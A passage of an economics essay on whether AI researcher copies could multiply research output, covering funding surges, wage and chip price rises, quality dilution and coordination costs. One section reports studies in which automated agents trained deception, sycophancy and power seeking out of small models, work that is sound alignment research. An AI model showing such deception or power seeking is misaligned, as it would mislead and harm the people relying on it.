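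Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left, or 30 person-months. Their manager adds five people, each of whom needs two months to learn the project and takes up all of one colleague's time during those months. The other five programmers complete 10 person-months of work in that time. The full team of fifteen then needs another month and a third for the remaining 20, so the project finishes about ten days later than it would have without the new people. If a year of work had been left, the same five people would have shortened the project by more than two and a half months. Brooks's observation is about late projects because they have too little time left for the new people's work to make up for the time spent teaching them.

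Now suppose the manager adds five copies, each as good as one of the programmers and able to read everything it needs in a few minutes. If the work divides evenly, the project takes two months instead of three. Because copies can share background material and experiment logs in this way, Trammell expects the move from human to AI researchers to bring a large, one-time increase in the number who can usefully work together.

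This works only if the material exists. If the ten programmers haven't written down half of what matters, they have to do so before a copy can use it, and the project loses their time just as it did with human newcomers. But they have to do this only once, so two months of one programmer's time could prepare the project for five copies or for 5,000. Teaching 5,000 people one at a time would be impractical.

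The more shared background material a copy must keep in view, the more data its chips must fetch from memory for each new word. According to Epoch AI, this usually leaves part of the chips' computing power unused, so the same hardware supports fewer copies. A laboratory can give every copy the full history of a project, or it can give each a short summary and run more of them, but some copies will then repeat mistakes that the full history would have helped them avoid.

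Shared context therefore removes much of the teaching that Brooks described, but the manager still has to divide the work. The copies also diverge once they start work, because each reads different files and gets different results, so they have to tell one another what they have found. How much work this coordination takes among very many copies is a separate question.

### What happens when the surge ends?

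Because human researchers take years to train, a surge causes trouble after it ends as well as during it. People who enrolled in good years may graduate in bad ones. In Majumdar and Shimmotsu's model of a one-time increase in research funding, the number of science graduates first rises, then falls below its normal level and stays there for a long time while the market absorbs the extra people.

American science had a glut of researchers even before the NIH doubling. Romer counted the scientists and engineers working at universities who had received their doctorates within the previous three years. Their number rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, but the number with faculty posts stayed at about 8,500, so all the growth was in temporary and other lesser jobs. In the life sciences, 39 per cent of people with doctorates had no permanent full-time job in science or engineering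 five or six years after graduating, up from 11 per cent in 1973. Freeman and Van Reenen report that about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, while at most 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s could expect to. The fall in the NIH's real budget after 2003 made their prospects worse.

Copies avoid most of this. The company can shut them down or give them other work the same day, and it can keep their notes in case the project resumes. Human scientists can change fields too, as when physicists took jobs in finance, but many have to retrain and some of their knowledge goes unused. A general-purpose model can move from research to answering customers' questions without retraining. But if there are too few customers, the company still has to pay for idle chips.

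A surge of copies might still affect people's careers. The students Ryoo and Rosen studied avoided a profession they expected to be crowded. If today's students expect copies to do most research, many may choose other careers long before anyone knows whether the copies can work without people. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise needed to find and fix problems in it. A laboratory that later wanted more people to check its copies would have to wait years for them to train.

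## Would extra money raise prices instead of the amount of research?

When a research budget grows faster than the supply of researchers, some of the new money raises wages instead of paying for more research. How much depends mainly on how strongly the number of researchers responds to higher pay. AI researcher copies earn no wages, but they run on chips, memory and electricity, and the companies that sell these can also charge more when demand jumps.

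### How an increase in spending splits

Suppose that the quantity of an input supplied equals price^e, where e is the supply elasticity, and that price and quantity both start at one. Spending is price times quantity, or price^(1 + e). It follows that

price = spending^(1/(1 + e))

quantity = spending^(e/(1 + e)).

Doubling the spending then has these effects:

| Supply elasticity (e) | Increase in quantity | Increase in price |
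|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 5 | 78% | 12% |

If e is 0.5 and a field's payroll rises from $100 million to $200 million, the original researchers receive $59 million of the extra money for the same work. The other $41 million pays for 26 per cent more researchers at the new wage. If e is 2, the original researchers receive $26 million of the extra money.

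The gap widens in a larger surge. A hundredfold increase in spending buys 4.6 times as much input if e is 0.5, and about 22 times as much if e is 2. In a real market, the elasticity would probably change over such a range, because the first recruits can come from neighbouring fields but later ones have to come from more distant fields.

### Which engineers gained from defence research

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee used data from the Current Population Survey, which asks American households about their jobs and pay. He found that federal spending on research and development (R&D) significantly raised scientists' and engineers' wages, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), his data covered 1968 to 1994, and mechanical,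 metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not.

That contrast makes it unlikely that engineers' pay was simply rising everywhere. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of research spending, because a government that pays to design more aircraft often also buys more aircraft, and factories need engineers to build them.

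Pay matters so much because wages and salaries make up about three-quarters of R&D spending, according to Freeman and Salzman in *Engineering in a Global Economy*. If researchers' pay rises by 20 per cent and other prices stay the same, a given amount of research costs 15 per cent more.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If an economist assumes that 10 per cent more spending buys 10 per cent more research, the true increase would then be between 6.7 and 7.7 per cent, so most of the money would still buy research. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went to higher salaries, but Goolsbee himself wrote "a significant fraction" in his summary. In the formula above, his range corresponds to an elasticity between about 2 and 3.3 for everything that research money buys. The elasticity for researchers alone would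 be lower, since equipment is usually easier to obtain.

Public research funding can also raise wages at companies that receive none of it. In Goolsbee's example, computer manufacturers had to pay their electrical engineers more because government projects were hiring from the same pool. If the number of engineers is fixed, every engineer who joins a government project leaves another project, so any private research lost this way should be subtracted from the gain in public research.

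### Later evidence on researchers' pay

*Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) also found that some of the money went into higher pay. It examined a Dutch scheme that used tax relief to cover part of companies' R&D wages between 1997 and 2004. When the covered share of the wage rose by 10 per cent (from 20 to 22 per cent of the wage, for instance), pay rose by about 2 per cent in the short run and 2.4 per cent in the long run. The long-run effect would have been smaller than the short-run effect if new R&D workers had competed the gain away, though eight years may be too short for many of them to train.

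*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) is the main challenge to Goolsbee. It uses data on French companies and on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments may favour industries that are already growing or struggling, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which often follow wars and elections, to predict each industry's funding based on its usual share. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent for this reason, companies in that industry spent 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research. Goolsbee's argument implies that private research would fall. Moretti and colleagues suggest that public money may pay for laboratories that companies can also use for their own projects, or lead to discoveries worth following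 up.

A rise in private research spending doesn't rule out the possibility that the money went to higher wages, because a company that pays its engineers more spends more on research even if it hires nobody. Moretti and colleagues' figures on jobs and pay are more informative. They show that R&D employment rose considerably more than R&D pay, as it would if the supply of researchers were elastic. But most of this evidence is only correlational. When the team applied their defence method to jobs and pay, they found a similar pattern for French industries, but the results for the OECD and for individual French companies were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

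Moretti and colleagues suggest that researchers may have moved in from other industries or countries. If so, both studies could be right, because supply is elastic for an industry that can recruit from its neighbours but not for a surge across all of them at once. Freeman and Salzman report that the number of petroleum engineering graduates began to grow within two to three years of the rise in starting pay, so a supply that is nearly fixed this year may be quite elastic over a decade.

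### What happened to chip prices in 2026

The price of renting AI chips offers a fairly direct test of whether extra money goes into higher prices. Many AI companies rent these chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, which was no longer a new chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, an H100's owner received about $5,700 more a year for the same computation.

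SemiAnalysis gets its prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, so it knows this market well but has a commercial interest in it. It found that customers could not always get chips even at the higher price. Half of the providers it asked for 64 H100s or similar chips had none left, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

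Other price series are easier to misread. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks rental companies' public prices. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. But the November figure is the midpoint between two very different chips, AMD's MI300X at $2.92 and Nvidia's B200 at $7.99. The B200 reached the market only in September 2025, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Much of the apparent rise could therefore come from more powerful chips, which do more work in an hour.

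Comparing the same chips at two dates avoids that problem. The computing company Akash Network (2026) quotes the August medians from Sarı's index, which can be compared with the November medians.

| Nvidia chip | August 2026, per hour | November 2026, per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.38 | $3.92 | +16% |
| H200 | $4.47 | $4.61 | +3% |
| B200 | $6.22 | $7.99 | +28% |
| B300 | $7.98 | $9.32 | +17% |

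These percentages are approximate because the set of rental companies changed between the two dates. The index also excludes negotiated contracts. In May, Sarı found that posted prices for the H100 had hardly changed, although SemiAnalysis had already reported a large rise in contract prices. SemiAnalysis says rental companies often change their posted prices only after contract prices have changed, which may be why the H100's posted price was still rising in the autumn.

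The median price of chips released before 2020, however, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. A laboratory can't easily use these chips to make up for the shortage, because an old chip may have too little memory for a large model or use too much electricity for the work it does.

### Memory, servers and power

Using chips requires memory, servers, buildings and electricity, so the sellers of whichever is scarcest can raise their prices even when the other inputs are plentiful.

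Memory became scarce in early 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds were heading for about five times (DDR5) and four times (LPDDR5) their level a year earlier. Even if memory accounted for only 10 per cent of a server's cost, a fivefold rise in its price would make the whole server 40 per cent more expensive.

According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by considerably more than their component costs had risen, to protect their profit margins. The part of the increase above their added costs is a clear example of price capture. Some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned new projects because servers were too expensive, which left fewer chips to rent. SemiAnalysis also reports that rental companies rushed to buy hardware before prices rose further, which worsened the shortage.

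Higher rents did help supply in one way, by making older chips worth running for longer. Many H100 customers renewed their contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028, although market observers had expected rents to fall considerably.

Electricity supply sets a limit that chip makers cannot remove. By SemiAnalysis's figures, 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the data centre's other power use. A million of these chips would need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Prices for gas turbines and data centre space have also jumped. Cunningham and colleagues warn that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit how fast computing power grows.

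Capital spending is a poor guide to how much computing power companies have added, because it depends on price as well as quantity. If AI companies spend 80 per cent more on equipment whose price has risen 40 per cent, they get only 29 per cent more equipment. The same is true of a chip maker's revenue. If its profit margin rises, its prices have grown faster than its costs, but a newer chip may still be cheaper for the same amount of computation.

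We can't calculate a supply elasticity for computing power from these price rises. Suppose the number of chips doubled in a year in which rents rose by 40 per cent. Dividing the growth in quantity by the growth in price would give an elasticity of 2.5. But chip makers would have started making many of those chips long before rents rose, so 2.5 would overstate how much supply responds to price. To estimate the elasticity, an economist would need a jump in demand that chip makers had not foreseen, much as Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence budgets.

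### Research or customers

A laboratory that already has its chips still gives up revenue when it uses them for research. Suppose it rents ten chips at $2 an hour each under an old contract, and each could earn $5 an hour by answering customers' requests. Eight hours' rent on all ten is $160, which the laboratory owes however it uses them. If it runs research copies on them for those eight hours, the real cost is the $400 that customers would have paid. Economists call this the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use.

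Now suppose the model improves and customers will pay twice as much for its work. The same eight hours of research would then cost $800 in lost revenue, even though the rent hasn't changed. The chips become more valuable when others want to use them, much as an engineer's pay rises when an employer has to match outside offers.

This cost can rise quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that the annualised revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion three months later. It also argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. SemiAnalysis bases that estimate partly on its own experience with the tools, which may be better than most companies'.

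A higher opportunity cost doesn't necessarily mean less research. Better copies are more valuable to the laboratory as well as to its customers, and a company racing its competitors may give up a lot of revenue for a few months' lead. In principle, it should move chips from sales to research until an extra hour of chip time is worth the same in either use. If an improvement makes copies ten times as useful for research but only twice as useful to customers, the laboratory should devote more of its chips to research, even though each hour costs it more in lost sales.

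Running research copies also costs less when customer demand is low. A laboratory that has enough chips for its busiest hours can run research copies at night for little more than the cost of electricity. Using the chips for research still has a cost if the company withholds its best model from customers, because it could use them to serve an older model or rent them out. SemiAnalysis reports that some companies have sublet parts of their rented clusters.

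The price of computing power partly determines whether AI can replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". Suppose a copy needs 400 hours of H100 time to do work that a person would do for $800. The copy is cheaper than the person if an hour costs $1.70, for a total of $680, but the same model is more expensive than the person if an hour costs $2.35, for a total of $940.

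### Pay for the people who remain

Human AI researchers are also scarce. If copies do most of a project but people must do the rest, each hour of those people's time keeps more copies productive, so laboratories will pay more for it. Chan and colleagues count only roughly 10,000 people at all the leading laboratories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers.

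When a researcher moves from one laboratory to another, the total number of researchers stays the same. The move may help the field if the new employer offers more computing power or a more suitable team. But a large company may hire researchers partly to make them more expensive for new competitors, which spends money without adding to research.

Copies could eventually stop extra funding from going into higher pay for researchers. If a company could get the same work from $1 million of computing power, it would have little reason to pay a researcher $10 million for it. It might still pay a few people very large sums for other reasons, such as keeping what they know from a competitor. But until copies can do the whole job, cheaper copies may raise the pay of the few people who can direct them.

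### One company's surge or everybody's

Who takes part in a surge has a large effect on prices. A single laboratory can take chips from other buyers, while an entire industry has to wait for factories to make more. If s is the laboratory's share of all chips, e the supply elasticity of the whole market and d the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises one per cent, the supply elasticity that the laboratory faces is

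(e + (1 − s) × d)/s.

Suppose e is 0.5 and d is 1. A laboratory with 5 per cent of the world's chips faces an elasticity of 29, so doubling its spending gets it almost twice as many chips at nearly the old price. If a group of laboratories with half the chips doubles its spending, it faces an elasticity of 2 and gets about 59 per cent more. If every buyer doubles its spending, the elasticity is 0.5 and they get 26 per cent more. The formula is exact only for small changes, because the shares shift as buyers expand. Still, it shows that a company could find computing power easy to buy just before its competitors expand too and make it scarce for everyone.

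According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, which suggests that they still have room to take chips from others. They have been reducing that room. SemiAnalysis reports that laboratories dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts, renew expiring contracts for their older clusters and have begun to compete for shorter contracts. A long contract protects a laboratory if rents rise and leaves smaller buyers to compete for the remaining chips, but it also commits the laboratory to the agreed rent if prices fall.

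Chip prices may fall after their initial rise, because supply becomes more elastic as new factories and data centres open, which takes years. Suppose that the elasticity, e, is 0.5 in the first year of a surge and 2 once these have opened. If spending doubles and stays there, the price first rises by 59 per cent and later settles 26 per cent above its original level.

The balance between supply and demand for chips can change quickly. In November 2025, when new supply arrived, renting a B200 cost only 28 cents an hour more than renting an older H200. From early March 2026, the B200's price rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, according to an index quoted by Tunguz, and the difference widened to $1.80. A laboratory that expanded in November would have paid far less than one that waited until April. These are market rents, so a laboratory with a long contract may have avoided most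 of the increase.

### Cheaper tokens and dearer research

AI laboratories can use better software to offset higher chip prices, an option that a research council funding human scientists doesn't have. Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending on chips, the supply elasticity of chips is 0.5, and better software lets each chip run twice as many copies. The laboratory gets 26 per cent more chips and about 2.5 times as many copies. Each copy costs about 21 per cent less, even though each chip costs 59 per cent more. Much of the additional money still goes to chip makers through higher prices. If chip prices had stayed the same, the laboratory would have had four times as many copies as before.

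Better software may also increase demand for chips. Suppose it lets each chip produce twice as many tokens, and the price of a token halves. If customers then buy three times as many tokens, serving them takes 50 per cent more chips. This is one way the price of a token can fall while the rent of an H100 rises.

Lower token prices don't necessarily make research cheaper either, because a laboratory wants completed tasks. The cost of a completed task is

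(price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) × attempts per success.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses a million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each success then costs $20 in tokens. A later model costs only $2 per million tokens, but it works for longer and uses 20 million tokens per attempt. If it also succeeds half the time, each success costs $80 in tokens. Even if it always succeeds, each success costs $40, twice as much as with the first model. And if a person paid $100 an hour has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the checking costs more than the tokens in all three cases.

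The number of tokens in this example is invented, but token use has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand for chips in early 2026 to groups of agents that run simultaneously and repeat their work over many steps. The firm used billions of tokens in one week at an average of about $5 per million, or $5,000 per billion, and considered the money well spent. A firm that looked only at the price per million tokens would have had little idea of its total bill.

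Comparing different tasks can mislead in the other direction. A new model may use 20 million tokens because it is attempting work that the old one could not do. It may also finish the old model's tasks with fewer tokens and fewer mistakes. Research would then have become cheaper, even if the total bill had grown. To test this, a laboratory would have to give both models the same research tasks, require the same standard of work, and count the failed attempts and the checking as well as the tokens.

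## Would the added researchers be worse than the existing ones?

Even if a funder can hire more researchers at the old wage, each newcomer may produce less than the people already there. Newcomers may be less able, they may be able but new to the field, or they may be just as good but work on projects that funders used to turn down. All three are sources of quality dilution, and copying an AI model clearly removes only the first.

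### Less able entrants

From 2002, the Danish government required universities to admit more doctoral students, and the yearly intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 by 2012. *Tapping into Talent* (Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, 2024) matched the students to their results on an intelligence test that Danish men take for military service, usually at 18. The average score had no clear trend before the expansion, but afterwards it fell by about 0.6 percentile points a year, or about 6 points over the decade. The larger groups of students later produced more innovation in total but less per person.

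A six-point fall is modest for a doubling, and the average male student still scored higher than about three-quarters of the men who took the test. The data exclude women, and a test taken at 18 is only a rough measure of research talent.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate a much larger fall over a longer period, with the average researcher's ability dropping by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The share of American workers employed in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s, so by this estimate the tripling would have raised research effort, weighted by ability, by only about half. If a third of the researchers in 2017 were as able as the average researcher of 1960, the other two-thirds had only about a quarter of that ability on average.

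Ekerdt and Wu infer these people's ability from pay, particularly the pay of those who change jobs, since nobody measured it directly. Researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay. If research was barely the best option for most of those who leave, the marginal researcher must be less able than the average one. But the data on job changes start only in the 1990s, so Ekerdt and Wu use a model to extend the estimate back to 1960. In the model, most of the fall comes from the growth of college education. The model also describes an expansion over almost six decades, so it doesn't show what happens when a field hires quickly.

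A surge doesn't have to attract weaker researchers. In Denmark, even among men in the top 1 per cent of test scores whose fathers were in the richest 5 per cent, about 90 per cent never started a doctorate. Better pay might attract some of them, so part of the money a surge loses to higher wages may buy better researchers. Other able people can't afford the training. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, a government with a small budget should spend all of it on helping students pay for their education rather than on creating more places.

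Some of the dilution is also temporary. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that young researchers are less able on average than older ones, because abler scientists keep publishing for longer. But a given scientist's work gets worse with age. A surge of young people therefore brings in many who will soon leave, along with some who are about to do their best work.

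### Able people in unfamiliar fields

A funder that can't wait for students to graduate can recruit established scientists from other fields. Ryan Hill and colleagues measured the effect of such moves across millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). For papers, they measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals cited in the scientist's new work with those cited in their earlier work. The further the scientist had moved, the less impact the new work tended to have. The same pattern appeared in research on COVID-19, which many scientists took up at short notice.

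Scientists usually choose when to move to a new topic, and those whose old work was going badly may be more likely to do so, so the move may not be the cause of their lower impact. The pandemic partly avoids this problem because it gave people in many fields a reason to move that was unrelated to how their own research was going. The moves may still have been worthwhile despite the lower impact per paper, since a virologist's rarely cited paper on an urgent disease may be worth more than the widely cited paper they would otherwise have written.

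*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a similar penalty among people applying to doctoral programmes in a new discipline. Applicants who changed discipline were less likely to be admitted. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage. Part of the penalty may therefore come from evaluators' doubts about outsiders, though the evidence on letters is only suggestive.

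### Weaker projects

If funders can recognise the best projects in advance and support them first, the extra money in a larger budget goes to worse ones. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) tested whether reviewers can recognise the best projects by comparing their scores for more than 130,000 R01 grants, which the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers, patents and citations that followed. They controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, because reviewers might otherwise seem perceptive merely by favouring famous scientists.

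Among funded grants, better scores still predicted better results. A score one standard deviation worse (a typical-sized difference between scores) went with 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer publications. However, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* re-examined the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth and found that the scores distinguished poorly between productive and unproductive grants.

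Both findings can be correct. A difference of 15 per cent is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but the productivity of individual grants varies so much that a grant with a worse score will often do better than one with a better score. If reviewers can barely tell the best projects from the rest of the top fifth, the projects they fund last are nearly as good as those they fund first, which is mildly good news for a surge.

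Neither analysis covers projects that never received money, and a very large surge would have to fund many of those. Jacob and Lefgren compare applicants near the funding line, but they measure how much a grant changes a scientist's output, not how good the proposed project was. Sampat's evidence on drug patents also comes from projects that the NIH funded, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the projects that a budget ten times larger would add.

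### What does copying change?

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the thousandth is as able as the first when given the same task and computing power. A laboratory can therefore expand without recruiting less able workers.

This may also mean that the history of human research makes copies look less promising than they are. Economists estimate φ, the exponent for existing knowledge, partly from decades in which the number of researchers grew and progress did not accelerate. If the average researcher was meanwhile becoming less able, ideas did not become harder to find as quickly as it seemed. In the models that Ekerdt and Wu use, long-run growth equals the growth rate of the workforce divided by 1 − φ. Allowing for the fall in ability makes predicted growth 1.85 times as high, which would raise an estimate of φ such as −2 to about −0.6. Progress would still slow if the number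 of researchers stayed constant, but less sharply.

Copying also has a disadvantage, because a thousand copies of the same model won't include an unexpected genius. A large group of human recruits who are worse on average may still include one who is better than anybody already in the field.

The effect on unfamiliar fields is less clear. A copy has no reputation or professional contacts to lose when it moves from chemistry to physics, and its training has probably covered both. But every copy would share any weakness the model has in physics.

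Copying an AI researcher does not improve the list of projects. If a laboratory has 50 promising ideas and 1,000 copies, it must test weaker ideas, put several copies on each good one, or have the copies propose new ideas. How much the last option helps depends on how good the model's ideas are.

### How good is the research that every copy can do?

In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did well at research when a computer could score each attempt and badly when the question was open-ended.

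In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train undesirable behaviour out of small AI models. They studied ten kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agent then received a score for how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour the method had closed. The evaluation disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

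For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research proposed their own methods. All had written a paper about at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems, which the research team then carried out. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

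The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have developed stronger ideas.

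For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. In an early study with a different model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised that version's score for good behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

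The open-ended experiment went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model is used to. An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

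The agents handled all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. This surprised most of the collaborators the team had surveyed beforehand. But the agents lacked judgment. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the team's own, but abandoned them after small or artificial tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the design.

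Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the faults were hard to explain by the reviewers' preferences. For example, one agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work. The team repeated one of the projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

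How much human effort copies of Opus 4.8 can replace therefore depends on how much of a laboratory's research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share for the leading laboratories.

### Many quick attempts or a few long ones?

With a fixed amount of inference compute, a laboratory can run many copies that think briefly or fewer that think for longer. If n independent attempts each have a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

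1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose the laboratory has the resources for either 100 quick attempts with a 1 per cent chance of success each, or five long attempts with a 30 per cent chance each. The quick attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and the long ones have an 83 per cent chance. On an easier problem, the quick attempts might each succeed 5 per cent of the time. If the long ones still succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the quick attempts would be the better choice, with a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

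This assumes that the laboratory can tell which attempt has succeeded. If it can't, and picks one at random, it has a 1 per cent chance of a correct answer with the quick attempts in the first example and a 30 per cent chance with the long ones. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each attempt was short and received a score, which an open-ended paper does not. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts and usually recommended rejection. Since both papers were bad, the experiment couldn't show whether those reviewers would have recognised a good one.

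Letting a copy think longer helps only if it uses the extra time. Kirgis and colleagues encouraged their two agents to spend their budgets, and the agents could see how much remained, but each used less than half. Giving such an agent ten times the budget might have changed very little.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model may not be. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts across a large set of problems. If it has a 1 per cent chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each will solve 63 per cent of them. But if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99, 100 attempts at each will still solve only 1 per cent, so additional copies add nothing even though each is as able as the first.

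### Do copies have the same ideas?

Chen and colleagues' agents often followed the approach that dominated the published research. They proposed 1,601 methods across all runs. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. For power seeking, in which a model takes harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage, 95 per cent used one family of techniques, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

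A similar narrowing may occur when people use AI tools. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million research papers. Researchers who used AI to write all or part of their papers published more than three times as many articles as other researchers, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. The researchers who chose to use AI may have preferred safe topics anyway.

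In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' similar ideas did not obviously hurt their results. The variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly while the scores kept rising, and on two problems the agents switched to another technique when it worked better. Giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. This may be because one well-known approach was good enough for these problems. On a problem where the usual approach fails, copies with similar ideas could all get stuck.

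The team also told two more agents to proceed only with methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently new. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods did at least as well as the old ones on the scores that the agents were trying to improve. In separate simulated conversations, the new method for power seeking worked much better than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy worked worse.

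The same judge scored the human ideas at 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, no more original than the agents' usual ones. But each novelty score applies to a single idea. Twenty-eight people with unremarkable ideas may still have a wider range of ideas between them than 28 copies that all have the same one.

Trammell expects copies to become more varied than human teams because neural networks are much easier to change than human brains. Developers could train copies further on different material or let them learn from different projects.

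The experiment with the novelty judge gives him some support, since a simple filter pushed agents away from their usual methods. But nobody has yet shown that a large group of deliberately varied copies does better research than the same number of identical ones. Varied copies would also cost more, because a company that trains 100 versions of a model separately gives up part of the saving from training it once.

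A laboratory could instead combine models from several companies, because the models might have different blind spots. In the repeat of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes as Opus 4.8, even though it comes from a different company and ran on different software.

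## How much does each extra researcher add when very many work at once?

A laboratory that ran a hundred times as many AI copies would probably not progress a hundred times as fast, even if every copy were as able as its best human researcher. Some copies would repeat each other's work, and others would spend time finding out what the rest had done or waiting for results they needed before they could start. The exponent λ in the research formula represents these losses.

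### Duplication, coordination and order

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random to test. On average, ten researchers will test about 9.6 different ideas, a hundred will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all of them. The first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the number of ideas tested by about 6.6, but the second multiplies it by only about 1.6.

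With a shared list, a hundred researchers could test all 100 ideas without duplication. Copies inside one company can easily keep such a list, but competing companies have reason to hide theirs. Bulut and Moschini (2005), in *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments*, report that models of patent races tend to show competing firms choosing projects that are more alike than is best for society. If three AI laboratories secretly test the same idea, together they spend three times what one would to learn the same thing. Some repetition is useful, though, because a second team may find a mistake the first one made.

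Sharing information also takes work. If each of 1,000 copies writes a daily note of 300 tokens for all the others, every copy has to read about 300,000 tokens a day. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 tokens for a person's working day. A million copies would write 300 million tokens of notes a day. The laboratory would have to divide the copies into teams and pass on only the notes that seemed important, so some copies would miss results they needed.

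*Agon* (2026) describes a system built to run many research projects at once, with separate groups of agents for ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. Adding projects is easy because every group can reuse the same instructions. The main difficulty is deciding which projects to continue or stop and which results other groups need.

Some steps also have to happen in order. Imagine a team of copies that improves a program in rounds. In each round, every copy tries a different change, and the next round starts from the best one. If the gains from these changes follow a bell curve around zero, the best of 10 changes will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 copies to 1,000 therefore only about doubles the gain per round. The returns would be higher if a few changes were far better than a bell curve predicts,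 because more copies would be more likely to find one. Even then, the second round couldn't start until the first had finished.

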